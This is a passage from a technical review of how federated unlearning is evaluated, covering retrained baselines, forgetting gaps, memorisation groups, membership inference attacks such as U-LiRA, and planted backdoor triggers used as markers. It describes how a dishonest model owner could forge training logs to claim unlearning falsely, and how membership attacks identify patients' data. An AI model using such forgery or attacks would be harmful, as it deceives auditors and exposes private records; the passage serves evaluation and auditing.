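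Zeroing reduced accuracy on the digit 0 to 0% at all nine clients, although eight of them had not requested unlearning. This is over-forgetting, because a retrained model would have learned to recognize the digit from those eight clients' data. A retrained baseline would have exposed the problem, whereas a target of 0% accuracy makes the result at client 1 look like perfect forgetting. Overall accuracy fell by almost seven points, and losing one of the ten digits could account for most of that.

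The digit results also show why the further-trained control is useful. The original model recognised only 26% to 29% of the zeros at the three USPS clients. After Delete, it recognised 52% to 54%, although the request covered only client 1's data. Removing some MNIST zeros is unlikely to have improved the model's recognition of USPS zeros. The original model had probably not finished learning, and the additional training helped. A control that gets the same additional training is needed to separate that improvement from the effect of deletion.

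On the image tasks, accuracy on client 1's class 0 fell by 12 and 17 points, which Huang and colleagues call partial forgetting. Those drops may be the right size, too small or too large. In the nine-class task, client 9's accuracy on the same class fell by 26 points, more than twice client 1's loss, so the drop was hardly specific to the data the federation was supposed to forget.

### What a match with retraining proves

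Thudi and colleagues argue that closeness to a retrained model cannot define unlearning, because training on different datasets can produce the same parameters.

Their argument starts from how training works. At each step, the software takes a small batch of examples, works out how each would change the parameters and applies the average change. Two different batches can produce almost the same average. A dishonest model owner can therefore go through the training log, find every batch that contains an unwanted example and look for a substitute batch without it. If w_i are the parameters before step i, and g(w_i, b) are the parameters that result from training on batch b, the substitute passes as long as

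distance between w_(i+1) and g(w_i, b) ≤ ε

where ε is a small allowance for rounding. The forged log ends in exactly the same model but contains no trace of the example. The owner could claim to have unlearned it without changing a single parameter. Thudi and colleagues conclude that only the procedure can support a claim of unlearning, and that somebody outside has to be able to audit it.

Later work suggests that such forgeries are harder to produce than this implies. Suliman and colleagues found that the errors left by forged batches were often several orders of magnitude larger than rounding errors, so a verifier who recomputes the steps would notice them. They also cite a stricter analysis by Baluta and colleagues, which allows no error and proves that existing attacks can't meet that standard. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows theoretically that, under certain assumptions about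 the data, a randomly drawn example has a vanishingly small chance of reproducing the required update, though this doesn't rule out examples engineered to do so. *zkUnlearner* (2025) responds to the call for audits with a system in which the owner proves that it ran the unlearning procedure correctly, with defences against two known ways of forging.

These replies make training logs more trustworthy, but they don't help an evaluator who compares only accuracies, which reveal far less than a log. Chen and Shu tested FedRecovery on outlining polyps. On the withdrawn data, the unlearned model's overlap with the correct outlines was 0.564 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the retrained model's was 0.557. A membership inference test on the unlearned model scored 0.770, where 0.5 is ideal. The unlearned model did the task about as well as the retrained one, but it still revealed some information about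 who had been in the training data.

A gap well outside the baseline spread is therefore good evidence that a method has not reproduced retraining. A match shows only that the chosen tests found no difference, which is often enough for a researcher who is comparing methods and has no reason to cheat. But a regulator checking whether an operator removed hospital C needs records of what the operator ran. Those records are harder to assemble in a federation because the clients keep their training batches private and the server may see only combined updates.

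### When retraining is unaffordable

Six withdrawals with five seeds each require at least 30 retrained models, plus five original models if all six withdrawals use the same split. One retraining on CIFAR-10 took Balordi and colleagues 651 seconds, so 30 would take about five and a half hours. For a large model trained across real hospitals, 30 retrainings may be infeasible.

The computation needed for a single retraining is a weaker reason to skip the baseline than it seems, because the savings from unlearning vary so much. In *Lethe*, every method except FedEraser was 15 to 107 times faster than retraining, counting only the unlearning step. Shao and colleagues' method was 1.4 to 3.2 times faster, and the client-selection method in *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* used 57% to 61% less computation. An operator who would save only half the computation might do better to retrain.

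Besides being expensive, retraining requires the same clients and resources to still be available, as *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) points out. If some remaining clients have gone offline, the baseline lacks their data as well. If C withdraws while D can't be reached, for example, a model retrained on A and B will have learned nothing about tuberculosis. A correctly unlearned model would still have what it learned from D's data, so it would seem to have forgotten too little.

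The usual solution is a proxy: a smaller federation, often with public data and a smaller model, in which retraining takes little compute. A proxy can show that a method is broken, as gradient ascent plainly was in *Lethe*. It is also useful for debugging the code, choosing settings and measuring how much results vary between seeds. But an operator can't use it to measure how much information about the real withdrawn client remains in the real model, or how much accuracy a particular hospital has lost.

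To predict the real system well, a proxy should cut the number of clients before it cuts the data each one holds. When Chen and Shu enlarged their federation while keeping α fixed, the retrained model's accuracy on the withdrawn data stayed high. Giving each client fewer examples did more damage, lowering accuracy on the remaining data and making FedCARE unstable. As far as possible, the proxy should also keep the withdrawn client's share of the data and the number of clients that hold each rare class.

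These aims can conflict. Cutting every hospital's data to a tenth would preserve each hospital's weight in the average, but it would leave D with only 10 of its 100 tuberculosis scans. If two of them went into its test set, D's accuracy on tuberculosis could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. It would be better to keep all of D's data and accept that its weight in the average is too high.

An operator with enough compute for one full-scale retraining should still do it. A single retrained model shows roughly where the target lies but not how much retrained models vary, so the proxy is needed for a provisional estimate of that variation. This estimate is reliable only if the full-scale model varies about as much as the small one, so a gap between the unlearned and retrained models that is only slightly larger than the estimated variation should count as inconclusive.

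## Measuring forgetting by accuracy on the withdrawn data

Once the evaluator has several retrained models, forgetting can be measured as a difference in accuracy on the withdrawn data:

forgetting gap = u − m

Here u is the unlearned model's accuracy on the withdrawn data and m is the retrained models' mean accuracy on the same data. A positive gap means the unlearned model does better than models that never saw the data, so some of the client's influence probably remains. A negative gap beyond the baseline spread is over-forgetting.

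It helps to compare a method's gap from the retrained model with the accuracy drop that retraining itself causes. On the blood cell data in *Lethe*, retraining lowered accuracy on the withdrawn data by 7.8 points. FedEraser lowered it by only about half as much, while FedRecovery ended 1.5 points above the retrained model and FedQUIT 5.7 points below it.

The evaluator should test the model on the examples the client trained on. Accuracy on new examples from the same client shows whether the model still performs well on that kind of data, but not whether it has memorised particular records. Chen and Shu score their models on each client's "evaluation data". These may be held-out images, since the original model scores only 48.5% on the withdrawn blood cells, which is low for images it trained on. If so, the scores are weak evidence about memorisation.

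### Why zero is the wrong target

Some papers still treat lower accuracy on the withdrawn data as better. Nguyen and Pham define the goal of unlearning as staying close to the retrained model on both the remaining and the withdrawn data. But in their experiments, they take a lower score on the withdrawn data as a sign of "stronger removal" and rank methods by it. The table gives some of their accuracies, in percent, for CIFAR-10 with very uneven clients. PDF is their client-selection method, shown at its middle setting.

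| Model | Withdrawn data | Forgetting gap (points) | Remaining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 6.93 | 0 | 55.28 |
| PDF | 0.00 | −6.93 | 54.48 |
| FedRecovery | 0.77 | −6.16 | 37.12 |
| FUSED | 6.14 | −0.79 | 49.85 |
| CONDA | 7.52 | +0.59 | 14.68 |

Nguyen and Pham rank PDF first and CONDA last, but ranking by the size of the forgetting gap swaps the two. Neither ranking is enough to choose a method, since CONDA has the smallest gap but does little better than guessing on the remaining data. Of the four methods, only FUSED comes close to a retrained model's accuracy on the withdrawn data and also keeps most of its accuracy on the remaining data.

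Aiming for zero accuracy on the withdrawn data does less harm in this experiment than usual, because the withdrawn client is the simulated attacker, whose labels are deliberately wrong. The retrained model's 6.93% accuracy comes from mistakes that happen to match those labels. An honest hospital's labels are mostly right, so a model with zero accuracy on them has lost medical knowledge.

### How a broken model can score 0% or 100%

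Chen and Shu avoid this mistake by reporting accuracy on the withdrawn data without rewarding a low score by itself, because a model can reach zero just by getting worse. The table below converts their client-removal results for seven methods into forgetting gaps, in percentage points. The first row gives the retrained model's accuracy. The digestive-tract images come from the Kvasir dataset and the lymph-node images from Camelyon17.

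| Method | Blood cells | Organs | Colon tissue | Retina | Digestive tract | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained (accuracy, %) | 40.7 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 9.2 | 75.9 | 78.4 |
| FedRecovery | +1.5 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −3.0 | −3.4 | −4.0 |
| FedEraser | +3.8 | +1.1 | −0.1 | +4.0 | +6.4 | −9.9 |
| FedQUIT | −5.7 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −8.4 | −75.9 | −2.9 |
| BFU | +0.1 | −8.1 | −0.2 | +90.8 | −75.9 | −28.7 |
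| Weight negation | −22.4 | −1.4 | −1.8 | −9.2 | −75.9 | −23.4 |
| Projected gradient ascent | −29.9 | −5.9 | −2.2 | +26.0 | −75.9 | −27.2 |
| Gradient ascent | −40.7 | −8.1 | −0.2 | +90.8 | −75.9 | −28.7 |

Gradient ascent's 0% on the withdrawn blood cells and its 100% on the withdrawn retinal scans can both come from a model that gives every image the same label. If that label is c, the model's accuracy on any dataset is the share of examples labelled c:

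accuracy = n_c / n

Suppose a ruined model labels every scan in the hospital example as tuberculosis. Hospital C has 1,400 tuberculosis scans out of 1,500, so the model scores 93% on C's data. The remaining hospitals have 100 out of 8,500, so it scores 1.2% on theirs. If the same model labelled every scan as a disease that C never sees, it would score zero on C's data. In both cases, the score on C's data depends on which label the model assigns to every scan and does not measure what it has retained from C.

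The *Lethe* results fit this explanation. Gradient ascent and BFU work in different ways, yet their accuracies are identical to three decimal places on the organs, colon tissue, retina and lymph nodes, for both the withdrawn and the remaining data. On these datasets, neither method's accuracy on the remaining data varies between seeds. Models that give every image the same label would produce this pattern. An evaluator can check for such constant predictions by counting how often the model predicts each label.

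A ruined model can still have a forgetting gap near zero. On the colon tissue, gradient ascent produces a model whose accuracy on the withdrawn data is 0.2 points from the retrained model's, but it scores 11.7% on the remaining data, where the retrained model scores 55.3%. A report of the forgetting gap should therefore always include accuracy on the remaining data.

On the digestive-tract images, FedQUIT gets every withdrawn image wrong, although the retrained model gets 75.9% of them right. FedQUIT still scores 50.1% on the remaining data, only 9.3 points below retraining, which makes the problem harder to spot. BFU also scores zero on the withdrawn images and loses only 5.9 points on the remaining data. A plausible explanation is that the withdrawn client's images came from one or two classes and that both methods erased those classes for all clients. Accuracy by class would show whether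 this happened. Ranking the seven methods by lowest accuracy on the withdrawn images would put five of them in a tie for first place.

### A metric that ignores the withdrawn data

Shao and colleagues use a verification metric, V, to judge whether unlearning has worked, but V leaves out the withdrawn data, so a model that has forgotten nothing can pass.

We can see this by calculating V for the original model, with parameters w_o:

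V(w_o) = F(w_o) − F(w*)

As before, F is the average error over the remaining clients and w* is the ideal optimum. If the withdrawn client's data follow the same distribution as everyone else's, the parameters that are best for all clients are also best for the remaining ones. V(w_o) is then only the small amount by which the original training fell short of the optimum. A retrained model would fall short by about as much, so the original model passes without any unlearning.

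Shao and colleagues point out that the difference between the two optima is close to zero when the clients are alike, and conclude that effective unlearning is easier in that case. This is true of the general patterns in the data, but a network can also memorise individual records, and similarity between clients doesn't remove those memorised records.

An experiment by Wei and colleagues on CIFAR-10 suggests how much V can miss. Their original model scored 95.0% on the training data, and three retrained models scored between 95.6% and 96.0%. If we calculate V from accuracy, as Shao and colleagues do in their experiments, the original model would be only about a point from the retrained ones. V would have missed a difference of roughly 19 points on the withdrawn data, where the original model scored 99.4% and the retrained models scored between 79.1% and 80.5%.

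Another problem with calculating V from accuracy is that V can be negative. The theory rules this out because no model has a lower error than the optimum, but the experiments replace the optimum with a retrained model, which an unlearned model can beat. FedEraser's lead over retraining on the organ images in *Lethe* would give it a V of −6.4 points. Shao and colleagues treat smaller values as better, so this would count as better than perfect unlearning.

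Their main results table also leaves out the original model's accuracy on the remaining clients. Without it, readers can't tell whether V would have flagged a model that had forgotten nothing.

The separate check on forgetting is better evidence. Accuracy on a class held only by the withdrawn clients fell from 77.09% to 0.3%, and the retrained model scored 0%, so zero was the right target here. But this is an easy test for their method, which keeps training the original model on the remaining clients, because further training alone often erases a class that none of them holds. The check provides little evidence about forgetting examples from classes that the remaining clients share, where memorised records are more likely to survive.

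### When the average hides a failure

Even a forgetting gap of zero can result from two errors that cancel out. Suppose the withdrawn client holds 100 photographs of a class that nobody else has and 500 photographs of shared classes. The retrained model gets none of the exclusive class and 84% of the others right, for a total of 420 out of 600. An unlearned model also gets 420 right if it still recognises 60 of the exclusive photographs and its accuracy on the shared classes drops to 72%, so the gap is zero despite both errors.

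Separating the classes would reveal this case, but the same cancellation can happen within a class. A model may remember a few unusual photographs and do slightly worse on many ordinary ones. Wei and colleagues designed Grouped Memorization Evaluation, which has four steps, to detect this.

1. Train J models from scratch without the withdrawn client. Wei and colleagues use three.
2. Give every withdrawn example x a memorisation score, which is high if the original model gets x right and the retrained models do not.
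3. Sort the examples by score and divide them into groups. Wei and colleagues use the top 5%, the next three bands of 5%, and the remaining 80%.
4. Compare the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy within each group.

The memorisation score is

mem(x) = Pr[original model labels x correctly] − (1/J) · sum over j of Pr[retrained model j labels x correctly]

and the difference for group T_p is

ΔM_p = | accuracy of unlearned model on T_p − accuracy of retrained model on T_p |

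Strictly, each probability is the chance that a newly trained model labels x correctly. With only a few models, the evaluator can approximate it with the probability each model assigns to the correct label.

For a blurred tuberculosis scan from hospital C, the original model might give the correct label a probability of 0.98, while three retrained models give it 0.10, 0.25 and 0.05. The mean for the retrained models is 0.13, so the memorisation score is 0.98 − 0.13 = 0.85. For a typical scan, the original model might give 0.99 and the retrained models an average of 0.95, for a score of 0.04. The original model classified the blurred scan correctly mainly because it had trained on it, whereas any model trained on similar scans would classify the typical one correctly.

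Wei and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, with ten uneven clients, one of which left. The table compares the percentage accuracy of retraining with that of FedOSD and their own method, FedMemPrune. FedOSD is a form of gradient ascent that tries to avoid conflicts with the remaining clients' training. FedMemPrune finds the parameters that matter least to the remaining clients, resets them to random starting values and then trains on the remaining data.

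| Withdrawn examples | Retrained | FedOSD | FedMemPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most memorised 5% | 21.74 | 56.09 | 27.25 |
| Next 5% | 22.90 | 43.19 | 27.39 |
| Next 5% | 26.09 | 42.46 | 29.71 |
| Next 5% | 29.13 | 38.26 | 30.43 |
| Remaining 80% | 65.28 | 62.30 | 63.44 |
| All | 61.30 | 61.53 | 60.37 |

Average accuracy over all the withdrawn data can hide incomplete forgetting. By that measure, FedOSD looks better than FedMemPrune, as it is 0.23 points from the retrained models and FedMemPrune is 0.93 points away. But on the most memorised 5% of the data, FedOSD's accuracy is 34.35 points above that of the retrained models, compared with 5.51 points for FedMemPrune. FedOSD has kept much of what was specific to the client, but slightly lower accuracy on another 80% of the data nearly cancels this excess in the average.

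The rows don't quite match the overall gap of 0.23 points. Weighted by group size, they average 57.2% for the retrained models and 58.8% for FedOSD, a gap of 1.6 points. Both gaps are small compared with 34 points, so the conclusion is the same with either figure.

The opposite failure, over-forgetting, also occurs. On CIFAR-10 with similar clients, Wei and colleagues tried resetting the parameters that respond most strongly to the withdrawn data, a rule taken from a method called SalUn. Accuracy on the most memorised group was 15.2%, close to the retrained models' 12.8%. But accuracy on the third group was 60.0%, against 77.6% for retraining, and accuracy on the common test set was 70.3%, against 74.8%. Someone who checked only the most memorised examples would have missed the over-forgetting.

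Evaluators should keep the sign of each difference, which Wei and colleagues' formula removes. In the same experiment, another rule for choosing parameters gave 52.0% accuracy in the second group, compared with 34.4% for the retrained models. The paper lists the same difference, 17.60, for this result and for SalUn's in the third group, where the model forgot too much rather than too little.

### Are the groups fair to the baseline?

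The memorisation score picks out examples that the retrained models got wrong, and some of those errors are due to chance. If the same models then serve as the baseline, their accuracy in the top groups will be too low.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose every retrained model has a 50% chance of getting each of 1,000 difficult examples right. An evaluator selects the examples that one of these models got wrong, about 500 of them. That model necessarily scores 0% on the selection, while two other retrained models score about 50%, so the three average about 33%. An unlearned model that behaved exactly like a new retrained model would score about 50%, and the 17-point gap would make it seem to have retained too much of the withdrawn data.

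Wei and colleagues' own results show why one retrained model is a poor guide to individual examples. They compared several retrained models on CIFAR-10, all of which classified most of the withdrawn images correctly but disagreed about a sizeable minority. Whether an image in that minority counts as "memorised" depends partly on the random seed.

Wei and colleagues do not say whether they used separate models for the grouping and the baseline, but their figures for CIFAR-10 with uneven clients strongly suggest that they did not. For each group, they report the mean and standard deviation of three retrained models. An appendix table repeats the standard deviations but gives different baseline scores, such as 15.89% instead of 12.15% for the top group. These look like the scores of one of the three models. The mean, the standard deviation and one score are enough to work out the other two.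 The table below shows the resulting accuracies in percent, with scores matched across groups so that each model's overall accuracy is close to the reported 80%.

| Withdrawn examples | Reported mean | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most memorised 5% | 12.2 | 0.0 | 15.9 | 20.6 |
| Next 5% | 20.7 | 0.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Next 5% | 25.6 | 0.0 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| Next 5% | 42.4 | 27.7 | 50.7 | 48.8 |
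| Remaining 80% | 92.2 | 98.2 | 89.4 | 88.9 |

Model 1 gets every example in the top three groups wrong and almost every example in the last group right, while the other two models perform similarly to each other. The most likely explanation is that model 1 alone was used to form the groups and was then also included in the baseline. In most of the paper's other CIFAR-10 tests, the standard deviation in the top groups is about 0.71 times the mean, as it would be if one model scored zero and the other two had equal scores.

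Including model 1 in the reported means made FedMemPrune, Wei and colleagues' own method, look worse than it was. Compared with those means, it scores between 5 and 14 points too high in all four memorised groups. Compared with the average of models 2 and 3, it scores 5.8 points too high in the top group and is within about three points in the other three. FedOSD still clearly fails, scoring 73.7% in the top group compared with about 18% for models 2 and 3.

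The correction also affects how many parameters FedMemPrune should reset. With no reset, further training leaves the top group at 86.6%. With 40% reset, overall accuracy on the withdrawn data is 80.7%, almost exactly the retrained models' 80.4%, but the top group is still about seven points too high. With 60% reset, the top group matches models 2 and 3 at 18.2%, but overall accuracy falls to 78.7%. None of the settings that Wei and colleagues tried matches retraining on both measures.

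On CIFAR-100, the three retrained models average 21.74% in the top group, with a standard deviation of 9.33 points. Given these figures, none of the three can have scored zero or above about 35%. Since none scored zero, the selection effect was probably weaker there. If one model was again used to form the groups, the other two are a fair comparison, and FedOSD's 56.09% is at least 21 points too high. If all three were used, a new retrained model could score above 35%, and the size of FedOSD's failure would be less certain.

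An evaluator can avoid the problem without training extra models. With five retrained models, the evaluator can use four to form the groups and the fifth as the baseline, then repeat this until each model has been the baseline once. The unlearned model should be scored on the same five groupings so that every comparison uses the same examples.

Fixed percentages are a poor way to decide which examples count as memorised. Wei and colleagues treat the top 20% as memorised on every dataset. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with similar clients, the retrained models' accuracy was 47.4% on the top 5% of examples, 98.2% on the next 5% and almost 100% on the other groups. Only the top 5% contained much to forget, because the retrained models recognised almost all the characters in the other three "memorised" groups without training on them. A cut-off based on the memorisation score, such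 as above 0.5, would adapt to the dataset. The evaluator should choose it before testing any method and report how many examples it selects.

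## Testing for traces that accuracy does not show

Accuracy measures only whether the model's top-ranked label is correct. A model can label a withdrawn scan correctly both before and after unlearning, yet still assign that label much higher confidence than a model trained without the scan would. In membership inference, the evaluator acts as an attacker who uses such differences to distinguish examples used in training (members) from those that were not (non-members).

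### One rule for every example

The simplest version, a population test, applies the same rule to all examples. The evaluator runs the unlearned model on the withdrawn data and on an equal number of examples the model never trained on. The evaluator uses half of each group to find the confidence threshold that best separates the two groups, then compares how often this threshold sorts the other half correctly with the 50% expected from guessing.

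This rule ignores how difficult each example is. Suppose the unlearned model assigns a probability of 0.60 to the correct label of a blurred tuberculosis scan from hospital C. Most scans the model has never seen get about 0.95, so a population test would call the blurred scan a non-member. But models retrained without C give this scan only about 0.12, so 0.60 is suspiciously high for a scan this difficult.

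### A separate test for each example

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) compares a model's output on each example with the outputs of models trained with and without that example. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the original attack, which has four steps, and adapts it to unlearning.

1. Train many reference models, some with example x and some without it.
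2. Take the probability p that each model gives to the correct label of x, and convert it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1.
3. Fit a normal distribution to the φ values of each group.
4. Compute φ for the model under test and compare how likely it is under the two distributions.

For unlearning, the first group has to change, because the attacker no longer wants to know whether the model trained on x. The attacker wants to know whether it trained on x and then unlearned it, or never saw it. In the adapted version, U-LiRA, the first group therefore consists of models that trained on x and then went through the unlearning method under test. The likelihood ratio is

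Λ(x) = N(φ; μ_u, σ_u²) / N(φ; μ_r, σ_r²)

where N is the normal density, μ_u and σ_u are the mean and standard deviation for the unlearned reference models, and μ_r and σ_r are those for the retrained ones.

For the blurred scan, suppose the unlearned reference models have a mean φ of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the retrained ones have a mean of −2 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The model under test gives the scan a confidence of 0.60, so φ is 0.41. That value is about 73 times as likely under the unlearned distribution as under the retrained one. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the model once trained on the scan is almost 99%.

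The evaluator estimates a separate distribution for each example, so the number of reference models limits how accurate each estimate can be. The estimated standard deviation has an error of roughly 27% with eight models and about 6% with 128. When a whole client leaves, the evaluator can use one set of retrained models for all of its examples, which reduces the amount of retraining. As with the memorisation groups, the models under test must stay out of the reference groups.

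### How much a weak test misses

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and ran each unlearning method on 40 different sets of 200 images per classifier. This gave them 128 reference models of each kind for every image they tested. Without any unlearning, the population test and U-LiRA both classified over 78% of examples correctly. After the two best unlearning methods, the population test's accuracy fell below 55%, and U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the population test's. The population test alone would therefore suggest that the methods left less trace of the images than U-LiRA detected.

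Both tests rank the methods similarly, so a test that needs little computation may be enough to compare them, though it understates how much each method reveals. The experiment was not federated and removed 200 images of one class at a time, so the size of the difference may not carry over to removing a whole client.

The averages also hid harm to individual examples. Every method made some of the withdrawn images easier to identify than before. NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the withdrawn data with ordinary training on the rest, also made nearly 70% of the remaining images easier to identify. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the extra training overfits the model to those remaining images. Recovery rounds in a federation could have the same effect on the clients that stay, so the evaluator should test those clients' data too.

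U-LiRA can be too weak because it assumes that scores are normally distributed, and an unlearning method may produce scores with two separate peaks. In a constructed example with such scores, U-LiRA reached about 58% accuracy, while a version without the assumption reached nearly 80%.

### Why the false-positive rate matters

Many studies summarise an attack by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The AUC is the probability that a random member gets a higher membership score than a random non-member, so 0.5 means the attack does no better than chance.

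Attacks with the same AUC can pose very different risks, and an AUC close to chance does not mean that every patient is protected. Suppose one attack identifies 150 of hospital C's 1,500 scans with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest, while a second has a weak signal spread evenly over all 1,500. Both have an AUC of 0.55. If each attack's threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 1% of non-members as members, the first still finds about 160 of C's scans. The second finds about 24 if its scores follow normal distributions, compared with 15 for pure guessing.

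Evaluators should therefore report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 1%, alongside average attack accuracy. This requires many non-members, because with only 100, a 1% rate amounts to a single false positive. Hayes and colleagues report average accuracy, so their results do not show how many examples an attacker could identify with confidence.

### Membership results in Lethe

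In *Lethe*, Chen and Shu found that a population test performed near chance. They then ran a version of LiRA calibrated against retrained models and, in an appendix, U-LiRA with eight reference models not trained on the withdrawn data. The table gives each attack's AUC, with U-LiRA's true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate in brackets. The last column covers the radiology questions.

| Model | Calibrated LiRA, blood cells | U-LiRA, blood cells | U-LiRA, radiology |
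|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | not reported | 0.48 (0.01) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| FedRecovery | 0.572 | 0.55 (0.02) | 0.57 (0.05) |
| FedEraser | 0.557 | 0.56 (0.01) | 0.48 (0.02) |
| PUF | 0.549 | 0.51 (0.01) | 0.57 (0.05) |
| FedDNI | 0.546 | 0.51 (0.01) | 0.57 (0.09) |
| FedCARE | 0.461 | 0.47 (0.01) | 0.51 (0.03) |
| FedQUIT | 0.455 | 0.49 (0.00) | 0.52 (0.06) |

On the blood cells, FedRecovery and FedEraser stand out in both attacks, so they probably leave a trace, though a faint one. Given one withdrawn image and one unseen image, the calibrated attack on FedRecovery would identify the withdrawn one 57% of the time. The evidence against PUF and FedDNI is weaker, because both score close to chance under U-LiRA. On the organs, colon tissue and retina, all the calibrated scores lie between 0.480 and 0.513.

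Chen and Shu write that U-LiRA exposes leftover membership "at a low false-positive rate rather than by AUC". Their figures don't support this. On the blood cells, the true-positive rates run from 0.00 to 0.02, where guessing gives 0.01. On the radiology questions they are higher, but the retrained model reaches 0.07, and only FedDNI exceeds it. The retrained model never saw the withdrawn questions, so most of this signal must come from something other than memory, such as chance or differences between the withdrawn questions and the comparison set. Eight reference models are also very few for a test that depends on the tails of a distribution.

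The signal is much stronger on the polyp images, where FedRecovery matched retraining on the task but had a membership score of 0.770. Gradient ascent was similar, with a membership score of 0.769. Its overlap with the correct outlines on the withdrawn data was 0.551, against 0.557 for the retrained model. FedEraser's overlap was further from retraining, at 0.597, but its membership score was only 0.505.

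Chen and Shu give no membership score for the original model on this task, so we can't tell how much gradient ascent reduced the trace, if at all. It may have changed the model very little, since overlap on the remaining data was 0.648, close to the original model's 0.640. By contrast, gradient ascent ruined most of the classifiers.

### Scores below 0.5

A score below 0.5 means that the withdrawn examples look less like members than examples the model never saw. This gives no extra privacy, because an attacker who knows it can reverse the rule and turn FedQUIT's 0.455 on the blood cells into 0.545, about the same as FedDNI's 0.546. Chen and Shu count FedDNI as leaking and say that FedQUIT matches retraining, although the two scores are about equally far from 0.5.

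Over-forgetting is one likely cause. Both FedQUIT and FedCARE were less accurate than the retrained model on the withdrawn blood cell data, FedCARE by 15.2 points. The most extreme case is FedCARE on the polyp images, where its membership score of 0.184 becomes 0.816 when reversed, the strongest signal of any method on that dataset.

Hayes and colleagues tracked this process in a language model that had memorised 100 random strings. After two passes of one unlearning method, the strings' scores largely overlapped with those from models that had never seen them. With further passes, the order of the two groups reversed and they separated again, and by the tenth pass the attack worked as well as before unlearning. U-LiRA detects over-forgetting because it compares the two distributions regardless of which is higher.

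The other possible cause is that the removed data is harder for the model, regardless of unlearning. When Chen and Shu removed one patient from a model that cleans up noisy CT scans, the retrained model scored 0.40, even though it had never trained on that patient and so had nothing to over-forget. The patient's scans were probably harder to clean, since the retrained model reached 24.66 decibels on them and 25.14 on the test scans. The target here is therefore 0.40, and a method that scored 0.5 would be suspect.

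The evaluator can avoid this problem by taking the non-members from the same client, for instance scans that hospital C held back from training. The evaluator can also use the same withdrawn examples throughout and have the attacker tell unlearned models from retrained ones.

### When a retrained model seems to remember

An older finding seems to rule out membership inference for federations. In *VERIFI*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022) split each dataset evenly among 100 participants and removed one participant. They fitted a simplified population test to the final model's outputs on training and test data, then measured the share of the removed participant's examples that the test classed as members. Even after full retraining, that share did not fall noticeably, and it was sometimes higher than if the participant had stayed. They concluded that this kind of verification is infeasible because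 other participants hold similar data.

The finding is a good reason to distrust an uncalibrated test. A model trained on thousands of dog photographs will be confident about most new ones, so a single threshold will class them as members of the training set. Calibrating against retrained models removes this effect, because the other participants' photographs raise the confidence of both the retrained and the unlearned models, and the test uses only the difference between them.

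Calibration can't determine which data the baseline should leave out. If a patient's scan is stored at both C and D, a model retrained without C still learns it from D. A calibrated test would then find no trace of C, which is the correct result if C has withdrawn. But if the patient had asked for erasure, the baseline would have to leave out both copies.

The lack of a retrained baseline weakens another of Gao and colleagues' conclusions. On CIFAR-10, the final model scored 87% on a participant's data if the participant stayed, and 85% if it left without any unlearning. They take this as proof that the model still retains information about the data and needs active unlearning. But the data was spread so evenly that a model fully retrained without the participant might have scored about 85% too.

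### Planted triggers

An evaluator can also plant a trace and test whether unlearning removes it. Before training, hospital C stamps a small white square on some of its scans and labels them all "tumour". The model learns to label any scan with the square "tumour". After unlearning, the evaluator stamps the square on fresh scans and counts how often the model still labels them "tumour". This rate should match the rate at which a retrained model labels such scans "tumour" by mistake.

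If the trigger still works, unlearning has failed. In Gao and colleagues' tests on MNIST, the trigger worked on 59% of stamped images at the end of training, although the server had run FedEraser.

If the trigger doesn't work after unlearning, the evaluator must first check that it worked before. Gao and colleagues could not get the model to learn the trigger on the datasets with larger images. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 84.8% of the time when the server used ordinary averaging. With Krum or the median, two ways of combining updates that limit the effect of unusual clients, it worked less than 10% of the time even before unlearning.

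Gao and colleagues propose a subtler marker. The leaving client takes its most difficult examples, gives them the wrong label that the model tends to predict, trains its copy on them and uploads the result. If unlearning works, the model's error on these examples should rise again. These markers survived Krum and the median well. They call the method "non-invasive", but it lowered the shared model's accuracy by 2.8 points, compared with 0.5 for the trigger. It also still measures the removal of something the client planted.

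A planted signal is easier to remove than ordinary data. Nothing in the remaining clients' data supports the rule "white square means tumour", and one pattern links all the stamped scans, so a method only has to break this link to pass the test. C's real scans share most of their patterns with other hospitals' scans, but may differ from them in hundreds of unrelated details. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) make a related objection in *Forgetting to Witness*, that a trigger test confirms only that the model has lost the pattern, not that it has lost the features of the samples that carried it.

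Karimian, Bagheri and colleagues (2026), in *f-fum*, tested both kinds of removal. In their method, clients alternate between pushing the model's predictions away from the original model's on the withdrawn data and keeping them close on the remaining data. For the trigger test, they removed one client whose data were mostly corrupted (66% in a federation of five clients, 80% in one of ten). In separate runs, they removed an honest client and applied simple membership tests. The table gives results in percent for CIFAR-100 with ten clients. KL and JS are two versions of the method that use different measures of the gap between predictions.

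| Model | Trigger success | Accuracy after trigger removal | Membership test, honest client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.2 | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| f-FUM, KL | 2.2 | 49.4 | 57.9 |
| f-FUM, JS | 1.0 | 49.1 | 57.7 |
| Weight negation | 0.4 | 46.2 | 52.5 |

Both versions of f-FUM almost eliminated the trigger, but on the honest client they removed less than half of the membership test's advantage over guessing. The two columns come from different withdrawals, so they don't prove that one model passed the first test and failed the second. The main results also don't include a retrained model, which might have scored above 50% too. Still, a reader could not have predicted the last column from the trigger results.

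Weight negation had the lowest trigger success, but it damaged the model most. Karimian and colleagues warn that a model may have low trigger success because it rarely predicts the planted class for any image. The membership result has the same weakness, since accuracy in the honest-client run fell from 52.1% to 45.5%.

A badly corrupted client is also a convenient test case because forgetting its data can improve overall performance. Both versions of f-FUM raised accuracy slightly when they removed the corrupted data. When an honest hospital leaves, the federation loses useful data, so forgetting is more likely to conflict with overall performance.

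### Relearning

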